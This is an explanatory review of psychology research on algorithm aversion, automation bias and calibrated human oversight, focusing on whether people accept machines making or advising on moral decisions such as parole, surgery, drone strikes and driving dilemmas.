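# Algorithm Aversion in Moral Domains and Human Oversight of AI Decisions

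## What are algorithm aversion, automation bias and calibrated oversight?

Algorithm aversion is a preference for a human's judgement over a machine's even when the machine's is identical, equally good or better. Automation bias is nearly the opposite. It means accepting a machine's output without enough checking, either by following a wrong output or by missing something the machine failed to flag. Years before today's chatbots, psychologists were studying both biases, mostly with forecasting tasks and simulated cockpits. They matter more now because companies, courts and public agencies that adopt artificial intelligence (AI) often assign a person to oversee it. This reviewer, or overseer, can accept, change or reject the system's output. A decision that departs from the system's recommendation is called an override. The arrangement works only if most overrides happen when the machine is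 wrong.

### Aversion and appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, propose that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a human after the same error. They give the example of a driver who leaves the usual route to work to avoid traffic, arrives twenty minutes late and shrugs it off. If a satellite navigation device makes the same mistake, many drivers become reluctant to use it again.

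In the first of their five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers and used real business students' application data to forecast how well the students had done. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts beside the true results, some saw their own, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their cash bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own. Those who had seen the model's forecasts and the results were less likely to choose the model than those who had not. The same thing happened in a second task, ranking American states by airline passengers, even though the humans' average error was nearly double the model's. The model forecast more accurately than the humans in every study, and 83 per cent of the 741 people who saw both perform had seen the model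 do better.

People lost more confidence in the model after seeing its forecasts than in themselves after seeing their own, even though the model's errors were smaller. On a five-point scale in the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. People's confidence in their own forecasts fell from 2.70 to 2.47 among those who had seen only their own, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Dietvorst and colleagues did not match the model's errors with human errors one for one.

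Participants in this work who had not seen the model err were more confident in it than in the human, so the work does not show that people dislike algorithms in general, though later papers often cite it as proof that they do. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) studied people who also had not seen the algorithm err, and found that they tended to favour its advice. Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight because it comes from a machine. For instance, someone selling a used car might get the same figure from a neighbour and from a website's price calculator, and move the asking price further for the calculator.

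Their simplest experiment asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph. Each then received the same advice, 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), and guessed again. Half read that the figure was the average of other people's estimates, and half read that an algorithm had computed it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm was an average. People moved 45 per cent of the way towards the advice when it was attributed to an algorithm and 30 per cent when it was attributed to other people. They also relied more on advice labelled as algorithmic when forecasting song rankings and when predicting how attractive one stranger would find another. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attractiveness experiment, and on average the researchers expected algorithm aversion.

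The two papers are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, because one concerns algorithms that people have seen fail and the other concerns algorithms with no record. People's choices also depend on whose judgement the algorithm would replace. When Logg and colleagues let people stake a bonus on an algorithm's estimate or a human's, 88 per cent chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66 per cent chose it over themselves. Some apparent aversion to algorithms is attachment to one's own opinion. That attachment may be stronger in professionals. In one sample, 70 people working in American national security, recruited through mailing lists, took little advice from any source, and when given an algorithm's advice they forecast less accurately than lay people did. The sample is small, but its members are closer to working reviewers than most participants in this literature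 are. A later meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues finds both aversion to algorithms and a preference for them, depending on the task.

The word "aversion" can also suggest that preferring human judgement is a mistake. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) note in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* that writers use the word whether the algorithm does better than people, people do better, or nobody knows which does better. The preference looks like a mistake only when the algorithm does better. On moral questions, people disagree about what a better answer would be, so it is harder to show that preferring human judgement is a mistake than it is in a forecasting contest.

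### Automation bias

A spell-checker can lead to both forms of automation bias. A writer who relies on the red underline to find mistakes will miss "form" typed for "from", because "form" is spelled correctly. The writer may also accept a suggested correction that puts the wrong name in a letter. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, calls the first an omission error and the second a commission error.

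In Skitka's experiment, 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target, report passing landmarks and respond when gauges entered the red zone. One group also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges never did. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six.

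Workload is a likelier cause of this than a belief that the machine was infallible, because the students knew the aid could fail and put its reliability at about 82 per cent, lower than it really was. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experimental literature and found that complacency sets in when several tasks compete for a person's attention, as they did in the simulator. Students with the aid still handled about 89 of the 100 events correctly, against 84 for those without it, so automation bias can occur in a system that performs better overall. The losses fall on the few cases where the machine fails, which are the cases the overseer is there to catch.

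### What the studies measure

Researchers who report that people trust or distrust machines may have measured different things. They commonly describe a decision and ask participants how acceptable it would be for a computer to make it. Others ask participants to rate how much they trust a system. Some have participants choose between a human adviser and a machine, sometimes with money at stake, and others record how far participants' answers shift after advice.

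*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour. Trustworthiness is whether a system deserves trust. Actual and perceived trustworthiness can differ, since a reliable system can seem unreliable and an unreliable one can seem reliable. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to rely on the system. Trusting behaviour is the act of relying on it, such as delegating a task or changing an answer. One often leads to the next, but not always. Some people say they trust a system but never use it, perhaps because the stakes frighten them. Others call AI untrustworthy but still revise their judgements after its advice.

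Acceptability is even less closely tied to behaviour. A patient may believe that a program predicts survival better than any surgeon and still object to letting it decide who gets a donated liver. That objection is about who should have the power to decide, and it may not affect how the patient responds to the program's advice. A low acceptability score is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer will override the program.

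For shifts in people's answers the standard measure is weight on advice, the share of the distance from the first answer to the advice that a person moves after seeing it:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose someone first answers 40, receives the advice 60 and settles on 50. The weight given to the advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it fully scores 1. The weight can't be calculated for people whose first answer already equals the advice, because the formula would divide by zero.

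A weight is also hard to interpret without knowing how good the advice was. When the advice comes from one other person picked at random, the most accurate policy is usually to split the difference, a weight of 0.5. According to Logg and colleagues, people typically give such advice a weight of 0.30 to 0.35. In a further experiment, participants gave a weight of 0.34 to advice they were told came from an algorithm drawing on 314 people's estimates, and 0.24 to advice they were told came from a single person. They showed algorithm appreciation but still underused the algorithm, since they should have moved nearly all the way to its estimate.

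### Calibrated reliance

A reviewer's reliance on an AI should match the correctness of its outputs. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. Reliance is calibrated when a person accepts outputs that are likely to be right and overrides those that are likely to be wrong. Calibrated oversight is review by people who do this.

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Its reviewer accepts 70 of the 80 right answers and 15 of the 20 wrong ones.

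| | AI is right (80 cases) | AI is wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | 70: final decision right | 15: over-reliance, final decision wrong |
| Reviewer overrides | 10: under-reliance, final decision wrong | 5: final decision right |

The final decisions are right in 70 + 5 = 75 cases. Accepting every output would have given 80, so the review lowered accuracy. The reviewer has some ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, having accepted 87.5 per cent of the right ones and 75 per cent of the wrong ones. But right outputs are so much more common that ten of the fifteen overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. On a yes-or-no question, an override improves accuracy on average only where the AI is more likely to be wrong than right, and a reviewer relying on a vague sense of unease will seldom identify such cases when the system is good.

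Counting errors gives each one equal weight, but they are rarely equally serious. The review was still worthwhile if the five mistakes the reviewer caught would have sent innocent people to prison and the ten the reviewer introduced each wasted someone's afternoon.

Simpler statistics would hide all this. The reviewer agreed with the AI in 85 cases. If a second reviewer also agreed in 85 but used all fifteen overrides on wrong outputs, that reviewer would finish with 95 right decisions. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that neither the rate of agreement nor a trust rating shows whether people tell good advice from bad. Final accuracy alone doesn't show this either, since somebody who approves everything from a good system will score well and catch no errors. The table also doesn't show whether a reviewer who accepted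 a wrong output was misled by it or already held the same wrong view. To separate the two, most of the 22 experiments collected a first answer before showing the AI's.

Every cell of the table also assumes that there is a correct answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that this assumption often fails for large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that answer questions and write in ordinary language. An LLM's answer may be partly right, or it may be ethical advice with no agreed benchmark. Researchers can easily count how often people accept a false date, but over-reliance on a moral opinion is hard to define because researchers must first decide which opinion is wrong.

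### Who reviews, and what people say about them

Three kinds of reviewer oversee AI systems. Officials and professionals approve or refuse individual recommendations, as when a judge reads a risk score before setting bail or a recruiter reads a ranked list of applicants. Operators supervise a system while it runs and step in when something goes wrong, as Skitka's students did. The main danger for them is a failure the system doesn't flag. Raters score or compare a model's answers for AI companies, which then train the model towards the answers that score well, so a rater's misplaced approval can affect every later conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct. The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to stay aware of automation bias.

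Most of the evidence comes from novices. They were the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and were often crowd workers doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments. A bail judge, by contrast, has training, a caseload and a reputation to protect, and any of these could strengthen or weaken the effects found in the experiments.

Researchers often claim that people reject machines' moral judgements but trust machines too much on matters of fact. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) makes a version of this claim in its survey of earlier work. It describes people rejecting algorithmic input in medicine, criminal justice and war even when it matches what a human would decide, and deferring to algorithms elsewhere against their own better judgement. The way people form trust gives the claim some support. Everett and colleagues distinguish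 confidence that a system performs well from confidence that it is ethical and sincere, and a machine could easily score high on the first and low on the second.

If both halves of the claim held for working reviewers, the problem would be hard to contain, because real recommendations mix factual and moral content. An AI that advises against parole might estimate that the prisoner has a 30 per cent chance of reoffending, then judge that this risk outweighs the prisoner's interest in release. A reviewer could object to the moral judgement and never check the 30 per cent estimate. But the split may be less clean than the claim supposes. The same survey by Protte and Mir Djawadi cites experiments by Krügel and colleagues in which people trusted an AI too much when deciding what to do in an ethical dilemma.

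## Do people reject moral decisions made by machines?

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) did more than any other paper to establish the claim that people reject machines' moral judgements. Bigman and Gray reported nine studies of how people react when a machine decides matters of life, death or liberty. They defined aversion as finding a moral decision less acceptable when a machine makes it than when an adult human does. This is broader than algorithm aversion, because most of the studies did not specify whether the machine was as good as the human.

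### Driving, parole, surgery and drone strikes

Most of the studies had about 240 participants from the United States and Canada. Bigman and Gray recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and typically paid them 20 or 30 cents. In the main rating studies, each participant read about either a machine or a human and then rated three statements from 1 to 5: that it was appropriate for this decider to make such decisions, that this decider should be the one to make them, and that this decider should be forbidden from making them. Bigman and Gray reversed the last rating and combined all three into a permissibility score.

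The table gives the average scores and, in the last column, the effect size d. This is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around their average. By convention, psychologists call a d of 0.8 large. The two approximate values are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Decision | Machine | Human | d |
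|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death driving decisions | 2.80 | 4.33 | 1.60 |
| Parole | 1.80 | 3.42 | 1.61 |
| Risky surgery, child dies | 1.91 | 2.81 | 0.79 |
| Drone strike, four children die | 1.69 | 2.97 | 1.26 |
| Same strike, no mention of compassion | 1.65 | 2.77 | 1.03 |
| Drone strike, both outcomes combined | 1.90 | 3.53 | about 1.5 |
| Risky surgery, child recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 | 0.62 |
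| Risky surgery, success rate stated | 2.49 | 2.94 | about 0.4 |

The driving and parole studies had the widest gaps, and their participants also received the least information. They learned who would decide but not what the decision would be, so they may have expected the machine to decide badly. The parole comparison also favored the human side, a state committee of legal and mental health experts and community representatives, over CompNet, a supercomputer that government agencies used for "calculations, estimates, and decision-making". CompNet had no stated expertise in parole, and participants read that victims' emotional testimony matters in parole decisions.

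Participants in the surgery and drone studies were told the outcome of the decision. In the surgery scenario, a car has hit a child, who will probably be paralysed for life. An operation could repair his spinal cord but has a 5 per cent chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. A doctor or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate, and the child dies. In the drone scenario, an officer or a system called CompNet fires at a suspected terrorist in a crowded suburb, misses him and kills four children. Participants also rated the human deciders below the scale's midpoint of 3 in both scenarios, so some of the disapproval was not specific to machines.

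Bigman and Gray then gave the scenarios better outcomes. When the strike killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to bystanders, people rated both the officer and the machine higher, but the gap between them did not shrink significantly. When the child recovered, HealthComp still scored 0.72 points below the doctor. People therefore weren't objecting only to bad results. They could still have doubted the machine's judgement in general, because one good outcome is weak evidence that a system will choose well next time, and the three statements were about who should make such decisions at all.

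In the first surgery and drone scenarios, Bigman and Gray described the machine as "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and the human as having a great capacity for it, which could have led readers to object to the machine. They therefore repeated the failed strike without those descriptions, and d was 1.03 instead of 1.26. They also left the descriptions out of the version in which the child recovers. The wording may have widened the gap a little, but it did not create the gap.

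### The role of perceived mind

Bigman and Gray attribute the aversion partly to mind perception, which is how much agency (thinking and planning) and experience (feeling) people see in something. In the parole study, participants rated CompNet 2.73 out of 5 for agency and 1.20 for experience, compared with 3.88 and 3.70 for the committee. A mediation analysis estimates how much of the gap in permissibility these ratings can account for by comparing the gap before and after statistically adjusting for them. The adjustment cut the parole gap from 1.6 points to about 0.6. In both surgery studies and both versions of the failed strike, it left no significant gap.

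The balance between agency and experience varied widely. Agency accounted for about half of the parole gap and experience for about a tenth. For the failed strike, agency accounted for about a sixth and experience for two-thirds. When the surgery succeeded, only agency made a significant difference, so lack of feeling can't be the whole explanation.

A mediation analysis also can't establish that low ratings of mind cause the objection. Somebody who dislikes a computer ordering a missile strike may rate it low on everything, and in the surgery and drone studies people rated the decider's mind after rating permissibility. A better test is to vary how much mind people see in the decider. In another study, of 485 people, Bigman and Gray varied the description of the human officer, and he scored about half a point higher on permissibility when they described him as strong in agency or in experience.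 The same approach failed for a machine. HealthComp introduced itself either in a flat computer voice, saying it had no emotions, or in an expressive voice, saying it had them. The expressive version raised its experience rating from 1.14 to 1.95, but permissibility hardly changed (2.29 against 2.43, a difference that could be due to chance). Bigman and Gray suspect that an emotional machine is unsettling, which would cancel any benefit. The test was also weak, since 1.95 is still near the bottom of the scale.

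### Advice and expertise

Bigman and Gray tried three remedies, including adding emotion and making the machine an adviser. To test the adviser role, they asked 100 people who should decide about the child's surgery. Of these, 64 chose the doctor advised by HealthComp, 32 chose the doctor alone and 4 chose HealthComp alone. Most people in this small study were willing to let a machine advise on a moral decision as long as a human made it.

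The remaining remedy, expertise, is the paper's strictest test of aversion because it specifies how good each decider is. When the doctor and HealthComp both had a 75 per cent success rate, only 7 per cent of participants chose HealthComp. That is algorithm aversion by any definition, although a forced choice between equals can make a slight preference look like a strong one. When HealthComp's rate was 95 per cent and the doctor's stayed at 75, 72 per cent chose HealthComp. For most people, then, a success rate 20 percentage points higher outweighed the preference for a human. The other 28 per cent still chose the doctor, whose failure rate was five times as high.

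Expertise had much less effect when people saw only one decider. In a separate experiment, participants read that doctors average a 75 per cent success rate, then rated either HealthComp or a doctor with a rate of 75 or 95 per cent. The higher rate made no significant difference, and the expert machine scored slightly below the average doctor (2.63 against 2.94, just short of statistical significance). The overall gap between doctor and machine was still the smallest in the table. The comparison is rough because other details changed between studies, including a line saying that each decider had three years of experience at the hospital, but it suggests that doubts about competence produced part of the larger gaps.

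Bigman and Gray also put one study in the supplement because its results were "somewhat ambiguous". Their summary is hard to interpret because they write that people often chose a machine over a human for a medical decision "despite" the savings from choosing the machine, which would make more sense if people had often chosen the human. Read literally, the result counts against the paper's claim. In one passage of the accepted manuscript they still refer to "ten studies", and in a footnote to the published version they mention a study of people's choice of decision-maker that they dropped during peer review. The evidence was probably a little less uniform than the main text suggests.

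### Does the aversion grow with moral content?

Bigman and Gray studied only moral decisions and acknowledged that people might also object to machines making non-moral ones. A German experiment, reported in *A Robot's Moral Advice Is Not Appreciated* (Arlinghaus, Straßmann and Dix, 2024), comes closer to testing whether people object because a decision is moral. It gave 317 people, most of them students, one of three hospital decisions: which X-ray machine to buy, which offer of ventilators to accept on a budget of 60,000 euros, or which of three patients should get an intensive care bed. Participants then watched a video in which Pepper, a humanoid robot, recommended the X-ray machine that would pay for itself soonest, the offer that would save the most people, or the patient most likely to survive.

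On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the robot's advice 19 points less helpful for the breathing machines than for the X-ray machine, and 39 points less helpful for the bed. They also reported relying on it 43 points less for the bed than for the X-ray machine. Using the same sample, Arlinghaus, Straßmann and Dix reported in *Increased morality through social communication or decision situation worsens the acceptance* (2025) that participants also followed the recommendation less often in the moral situations. The robot spoke in either a factual style or a sociable one, in which it disclosed things about itself and said "we". The sociable style made it seem more moral, and this unexpectedly led people to follow it less. Like HealthComp's expressive voice, the sociable style was meant to make a machine seem more human but did not make people more accepting of it.

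The drop is large, but the experiment had no human adviser. People might also have taken less of a doctor's advice about the bed, because people dislike being told whom to save. The kind of advice also differed. Arithmetic can settle which X-ray machine pays for itself soonest, but advice to choose the patient with the best chance of survival is utilitarian. It aims at the best total outcome, and many people reject it on principle. Myers and Everett, in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, report that people distrust advisers who give such advice. The German results therefore show that people resist a robot's advice more as a decision becomes more moral, but not that they resist it more than they would a person's.

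Familiarity may matter as much as moral content. In *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?*, Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2018) asked Americans and others on Mechanical Turk whether humans or computers should make 18 kinds of decision, from sentencing criminals to setting a car's following distance. In one survey of 98 people, those who had heard more about computers making a given decision were more willing to let them make it in 16 of the 18 cases. A repeat with 100 people found this in only seven of the 18. On one moral question, how to select patients for a kidney exchange, the average answer was close to "not sure". After reading a short article about kidney exchanges, people moved about half a point towards computers on a five-point scale. The effect did not clearly depend on whether the article mentioned that computers already did the job or did it well.

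Kramer and colleagues also told some participants that a human could override the computer, but this made no difference to their preferences in any of three surveys. The advised doctor in Bigman and Gray's study was popular, but that doctor makes the decision, whereas a computer with an override makes it unless someone steps in. If people care about this difference, adding a reviewer to an automated system may do little to reassure them.

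### Evidence from China and Germany

*Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025), a Chinese study much like the driving study, removes one of that study's weaknesses by telling participants that the autonomous system drove as well as the human driver. In both experiments, a collision sends a car towards two pedestrians. Swerving would kill one other pedestrian in the first experiment (254 participants) and the driver in the second (269 participants). Participants rated permissibility before and after learning what the human or the system did.

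The human driver scored higher in both experiments. In the second, the averages before the outcome were 4.00 for the driver and 2.27 for the system, an even wider gap than Bigman and Gray found for driving. Unfamiliarity is unlikely to be the main reason, since more than half of the participants reported experience with fully self-driving vehicles. After the outcome, the averages were 3.50 and 2.65. Much of the narrowing came from cases in which the driver or system chose to save the driver and hit the two pedestrians. For that choice, the human's score fell from 4.03 to 2.92, while the system's rose from 2.24 to 2.77. Participants had apparently given the human driver the benefit of the doubt, and withdrew much of it when he saved himself.

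Another Chinese team found no gap in permissibility. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) had 195 students judge a railway worker or an AI program that either diverted a trolley, killing one person to save five, or left it on course. The students rated the AI's behaviour as less moral than the worker's (53 against 62 out of 100) and more blameworthy (44 against 32), but no less permissible. When the choice was whether to push someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley, it made no difference whether the decider was human or AI. These students rated what the decider did, whereas Bigman and Gray's participants rated whether it should have been the one to decide, so a person could accept a machine's choice and still object to letting the machine choose.

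People also react differently when they can make the moral decision themselves or delegate it. *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, a doctoral dissertation from Karlsruhe (Hüholt, 2026), describes two experiments involving a real charitable donation. Participants could choose between a mosquito net for one child and vitamin A supplements for seven, or delegate the choice, some to an AI and others to another participant. In the first experiment, with 800 people, mainly students, 17 per cent of those who could delegate to an AI did so, compared with 6.75 per cent of those who could delegate to a person. In larger German and American samples, the corresponding figures were 27.8 and 18.3 per cent.

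This is the opposite of what aversion predicts, and it is hard to dismiss because real money changed hands. Hüholt argues that an AI offers an easier way to shed responsibility. People who delegated reported feeling less responsible, especially if they had delegated to the AI. But large majorities in every group kept the decision for themselves. The human alternative was also an unknown member of the public, whereas Bigman and Gray compared their machines with a doctor, an officer and a panel of experts. As Logg and colleagues found in forecasting, apparent aversion depends on which human the machine would replace.

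### Do trained people show it?

Nearly all of these participants were lay people judging situations they would never face. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) is a field study of American military cadets, who are closer to the people who might one day work with such systems. The researchers assigned 62 cadets on a military strategy course to work with an adviser for three months in a simulated command centre. The adviser, a robot with a humanlike head for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21, helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence and checking targets.

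The cadets then faced a wartime dilemma with five options. The two extremes were to sacrifice all the soldiers to save all the civilians, with about six million deaths, or to sacrifice all the civilians to save all the soldiers, with about four million. The other three were compromises. After making a first choice, each cadet received written advice to minimise total deaths by sacrificing the civilians. Afterwards, 48.8 per cent of those advised by the robot changed their answer, compared with 47.6 per cent of those advised by the human. The median answer moved one step towards the advice in both groups.

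The adviser then recommended the opposite, minimising civilian deaths. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer the first time, 28 changed it again. Every cadet who changed their answer at this stage moved towards protecting civilians, so random second thoughts are an unlikely explanation. However, most cadets had leaned that way initially, and about a third ended up more protective of civilians than when they started.

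Many of the cadets with the robot expressed the familiar distrust of machines' moral judgment. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another complained that it considered only the end goal. Cadets with the human adviser could be just as dismissive (one called him an idiot), but none questioned whether he was capable of moral reasoning. The distrust of machines did not show in how often cadets changed their answers.

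The study is too small to show that the robot and the human were equally persuasive. With 41 cadets in one group and 21 in the other, the true difference could be about 25 percentage points in either direction. But a larger body of German work had similar results. In a University of Regensburg dissertation, Wolff found that AI and human advice had comparable influence across nine dilemmas about sacrificing lives and twenty everyday ones.

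The cadets had studied ethical decision-making, but their average age was 19, and none was responsible for a real order. Tossell and colleagues also did not ask whether a robot should be allowed to make the decision itself, which Bigman and Gray's participants mostly rejected. The two studies are compatible on the narrower question of advice, since 64 of the 100 people Bigman and Gray asked about the child's surgery wanted the doctor to get the machine's advice before deciding.

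## Why do machines seem unfit to judge moral questions?

Bigman and Gray argued that people object because they see too little mind in machines, yet their participants found a machine that claimed to have feelings hardly more acceptable. Other researchers argue that people object to how they expect a machine to decide. Depending on the account, people expect it to pursue one measurable outcome, never make an exception, or give utilitarian advice. These accounts overlap, but they differ on what would make a machine acceptable.

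### Pursuing a single outcome

A route planner picks the shortest journey regardless of anything else, such as whether the road passes a school as children are leaving. In *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) call this maximisation, which means choosing whatever is likely to produce the most of a predetermined outcome. They give two reasons why people might object to it on moral questions. A maximiser has the same goal every time, while people weigh considerations differently from case to case. A maximiser will also break a moral rule, such as the rule against lying, whenever that improves the outcome.

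In their first study, 707 people on Mechanical Turk read about one of seven decisions that a health insurer makes, such as which customers to send advertisements or whether to cover a prescribed medicine. They rated how likely an algorithm and a human employee were to maximise, that is, to decide by data and measurable outcomes alone. They rated the algorithm 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale, and the gap was similar for all seven decisions. People apparently expect algorithms to maximise in both moral and non-moral decisions.

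Another 706 people read that the insurer might hand one of these decisions from an employee to an algorithm. They rated whether they would switch insurers on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes). The average was 1.81 for advertisements and 3.38 for prescriptions. People were more willing to switch over decisions that touched their moral convictions, and over decisions where they found maximisation less acceptable. These are only correlations, and the decisions that touched moral convictions more were probably also more important.

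Two further surveys, of about 600 people in all, addressed part of that problem. Unlike the German hospital experiment, they included a human alternative. Participants compared a person with an equally accurate algorithm for decisions ranging from who gets shop coupons to whom a helicopter rescues from a flood. The more moral conviction they felt about a decision, the more they preferred the person. One of the surveys also measured how important people thought each decision was, and the pattern remained after adjusting for importance. These results suggest that the preference for a human does grow with moral content.

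In the last study, Dietvorst and Bartels varied the strategy. They told some people that a new employee would decide which medicines the insurer covered, and others that an algorithm would. Half also read that the insurer would train the decider to maximise "specific concrete measures of outcomes" by weighing only measurable costs and benefits. The table shows the average readiness to switch insurer among the 1,500 people who passed a comprehension check.

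| Who decides | No training mentioned | Trained to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Human employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

The training raised objections to the employee by 0.56 points and to the algorithm by only 0.17, which makes sense if people already assumed that the algorithm would maximise. People therefore partly dislike the strategy itself, whoever follows it. But they still objected to the maximising algorithm 0.42 points more than to the maximising employee, about half of the original gap of 0.81. Dietvorst and Bartels suggest that this gap remains because people expect even an employee with this training to respect some moral rules. It could also reflect a distrust of machines that has nothing to do with strategy.

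The scenario did not specify which outcomes the insurer wanted to maximise. Many participants may have assumed that it wanted to save money. If so, they were objecting to a greedy insurer and might not mind a hospital that maximised survival. No participants read about an algorithm that did not maximise, such as one that could never refuse a life-saving drug. If maximisation were the whole problem, people should accept that algorithm as readily as they would accept an ordinary employee.

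### Freedom to make an exception

A decision-maker can be rigid without maximising anything. For example, someone who mechanically applies the rule "split the money equally" will never give more to the person who needs it most. Bartels told Chicago Booth, the business school where both researchers work, that people probably "don't want to toss out human discretion in matters of right and wrong".

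Two laboratory experiments at a technical university in early 2020 tested whether people would pay for such discretion. Participants assigned as workers earned money in pairs by dragging sliders to the middle of a screen. A computer then doubled the earnings of one randomly chosen worker in each pair and pooled the pair's money. People disagree about whether it is fair for the lucky worker to keep the windfall. Before the work began, other participants, called deciders, had each picked one of six rules for dividing the money, and the computer had drawn one of their picks. The workers did not know which rule had been drawn. They could pay 10 cents to choose who would apply it to them, or express no preference for free.

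In the first experiment, 60 workers could choose between an algorithm that applied the rule as it stood and a human decider who would see how both had done and could switch to another rule. Of these workers, 55 per cent chose the human, 18 per cent chose the algorithm, and 27 per cent had no preference.

Hidden bias in the algorithm can't explain this. People often worry that an opaque system, such as a credit model, is penalising them for their race. But here humans had picked the rule before anyone earned anything, and the algorithm could only apply it. If anyone could show favouritism, it was the human decider. Workers also did not know the rule, so they could not calculate which option would pay them more.

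The second experiment gave 58 workers a choice between the same algorithm and a human who would lose an entire 10-euro payment for changing the rule. This time 67 per cent had no preference, eight workers chose the human and eleven chose the algorithm. A human who was effectively bound by the rule had no visible advantage over a machine. Both samples were small, and students at a technical university may be unusually comfortable with algorithms. The contrast between the experiments still matters for oversight, because a reviewer whose employer punishes overrides is in much the same position as the human in the second experiment and may do as little to reassure people.

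The deciders rarely used the freedom that workers had paid for. Only five of the 35 deciders assigned to pairs in the two experiments changed the rule. All five went back to the one they had originally proposed, and none appears to have made an exception for a particular worker. Workers may still have hoped for leniency. In the first experiment, those under the human decider positioned 19 sliders correctly on average, compared with 28 for those under the algorithm, perhaps because weaker workers sought a lenient judge or because the prospect of leniency made people work less hard. Workers were never offered an algorithm that could make exceptions, so it is unclear whether they would value discretion in a machine.

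Not all evidence suggests that people want human discretion. In *Ruled by Robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) also studied who should redistribute money, and most of their participants preferred the algorithm. The working-paper version puts the majority at over 60 per cent and finds that worries about biased humans were not the reason. According to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Innovation & Competition (2022), people considered a division fair if it followed any recognisable fairness principle, even one they did not share, but reacted strongly against divisions that followed none. A worker who loses from an exception may find it arbitrary even if the one who gains finds it merciful, so people's desire for discretion probably depends on whether they expect to gain or lose from it.

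### Expecting a utilitarian

People who expect machines to maximise might also expect them to be utilitarians. Myers and Everett tested this idea in four studies with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom, and registered their predictions and analyses in advance.

The first study, of 1,008 people, used dilemmas in which one death would save several lives. In some, the death was the means of saving the others, as when someone smothers a crying baby so that soldiers will not find the people hiding with it. In others, it was a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas from a room of patients into a room with one person in it. Participants gave their own view and then read advice from a human or an AI, worded the same way in either case. Each participant saw one utilitarian and one rule-based adviser, on different dilemmas.

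People trusted the AI advisers less than human ones, were less willing to rely on them in future and blamed others more for following their advice. They also trusted utilitarian advisers less than rule-based ones when the death was a means of saving others. They trusted utilitarian advisers more when the death was a side effect, but mainly because 70 per cent of participants favoured the sacrifice in that case. After adjusting for how far participants agreed with the advice, Myers and Everett found that people trusted rule-based advisers more in both kinds of dilemma.

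The second study, of 1,030 people, kept the dilemmas in which the death was a means and added some about whom to help. In one, a woman can spend a week building houses for strangers or stay with her lonely mother, who is recovering from an operation. People again trusted the AI less, and they trusted utilitarian advisers less, whether human or AI. Agreement with the adviser explained the distrust of utilitarians in the dilemmas about helping, but not in those about killing.

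Participants were more surprised by rule-based advice from an AI, and by utilitarian advice from a human, than by the reverse. But the expectation that an AI will give utilitarian advice does not fully explain the distrust, because advising against killing did not let the AI overcome it. In the second study's dilemmas about killing, after accounting for agreement, giving rule-based instead of utilitarian advice increased trust in the human adviser more than in the AI.

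Machines may seem unfit to judge moral questions because agreeing with an AI's advice does less to make people expect to agree with it again. Myers and Everett asked participants whether their adviser would match their own view on a different moral problem. Among people with a human adviser, those who agreed more with the advice were more confident of agreeing next time. Among people with an AI adviser, Myers and Everett report that those who agreed more were less confident, and they suggest that people treat an AI's good moral advice as a fluke. Suppose a friend tells you not to abandon a colleague in trouble, and you agree. You will probably conclude that the friend is loyal and expect to agree about other things too. If a chatbot gives the same advice, you may draw no conclusion about its values. The effect was small in the first study and clearer in the second. The reported tests show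 that agreement had a different effect for human and AI advisers, but they would also fit a milder pattern, in which agreeing with an AI raises people's expectations by less.

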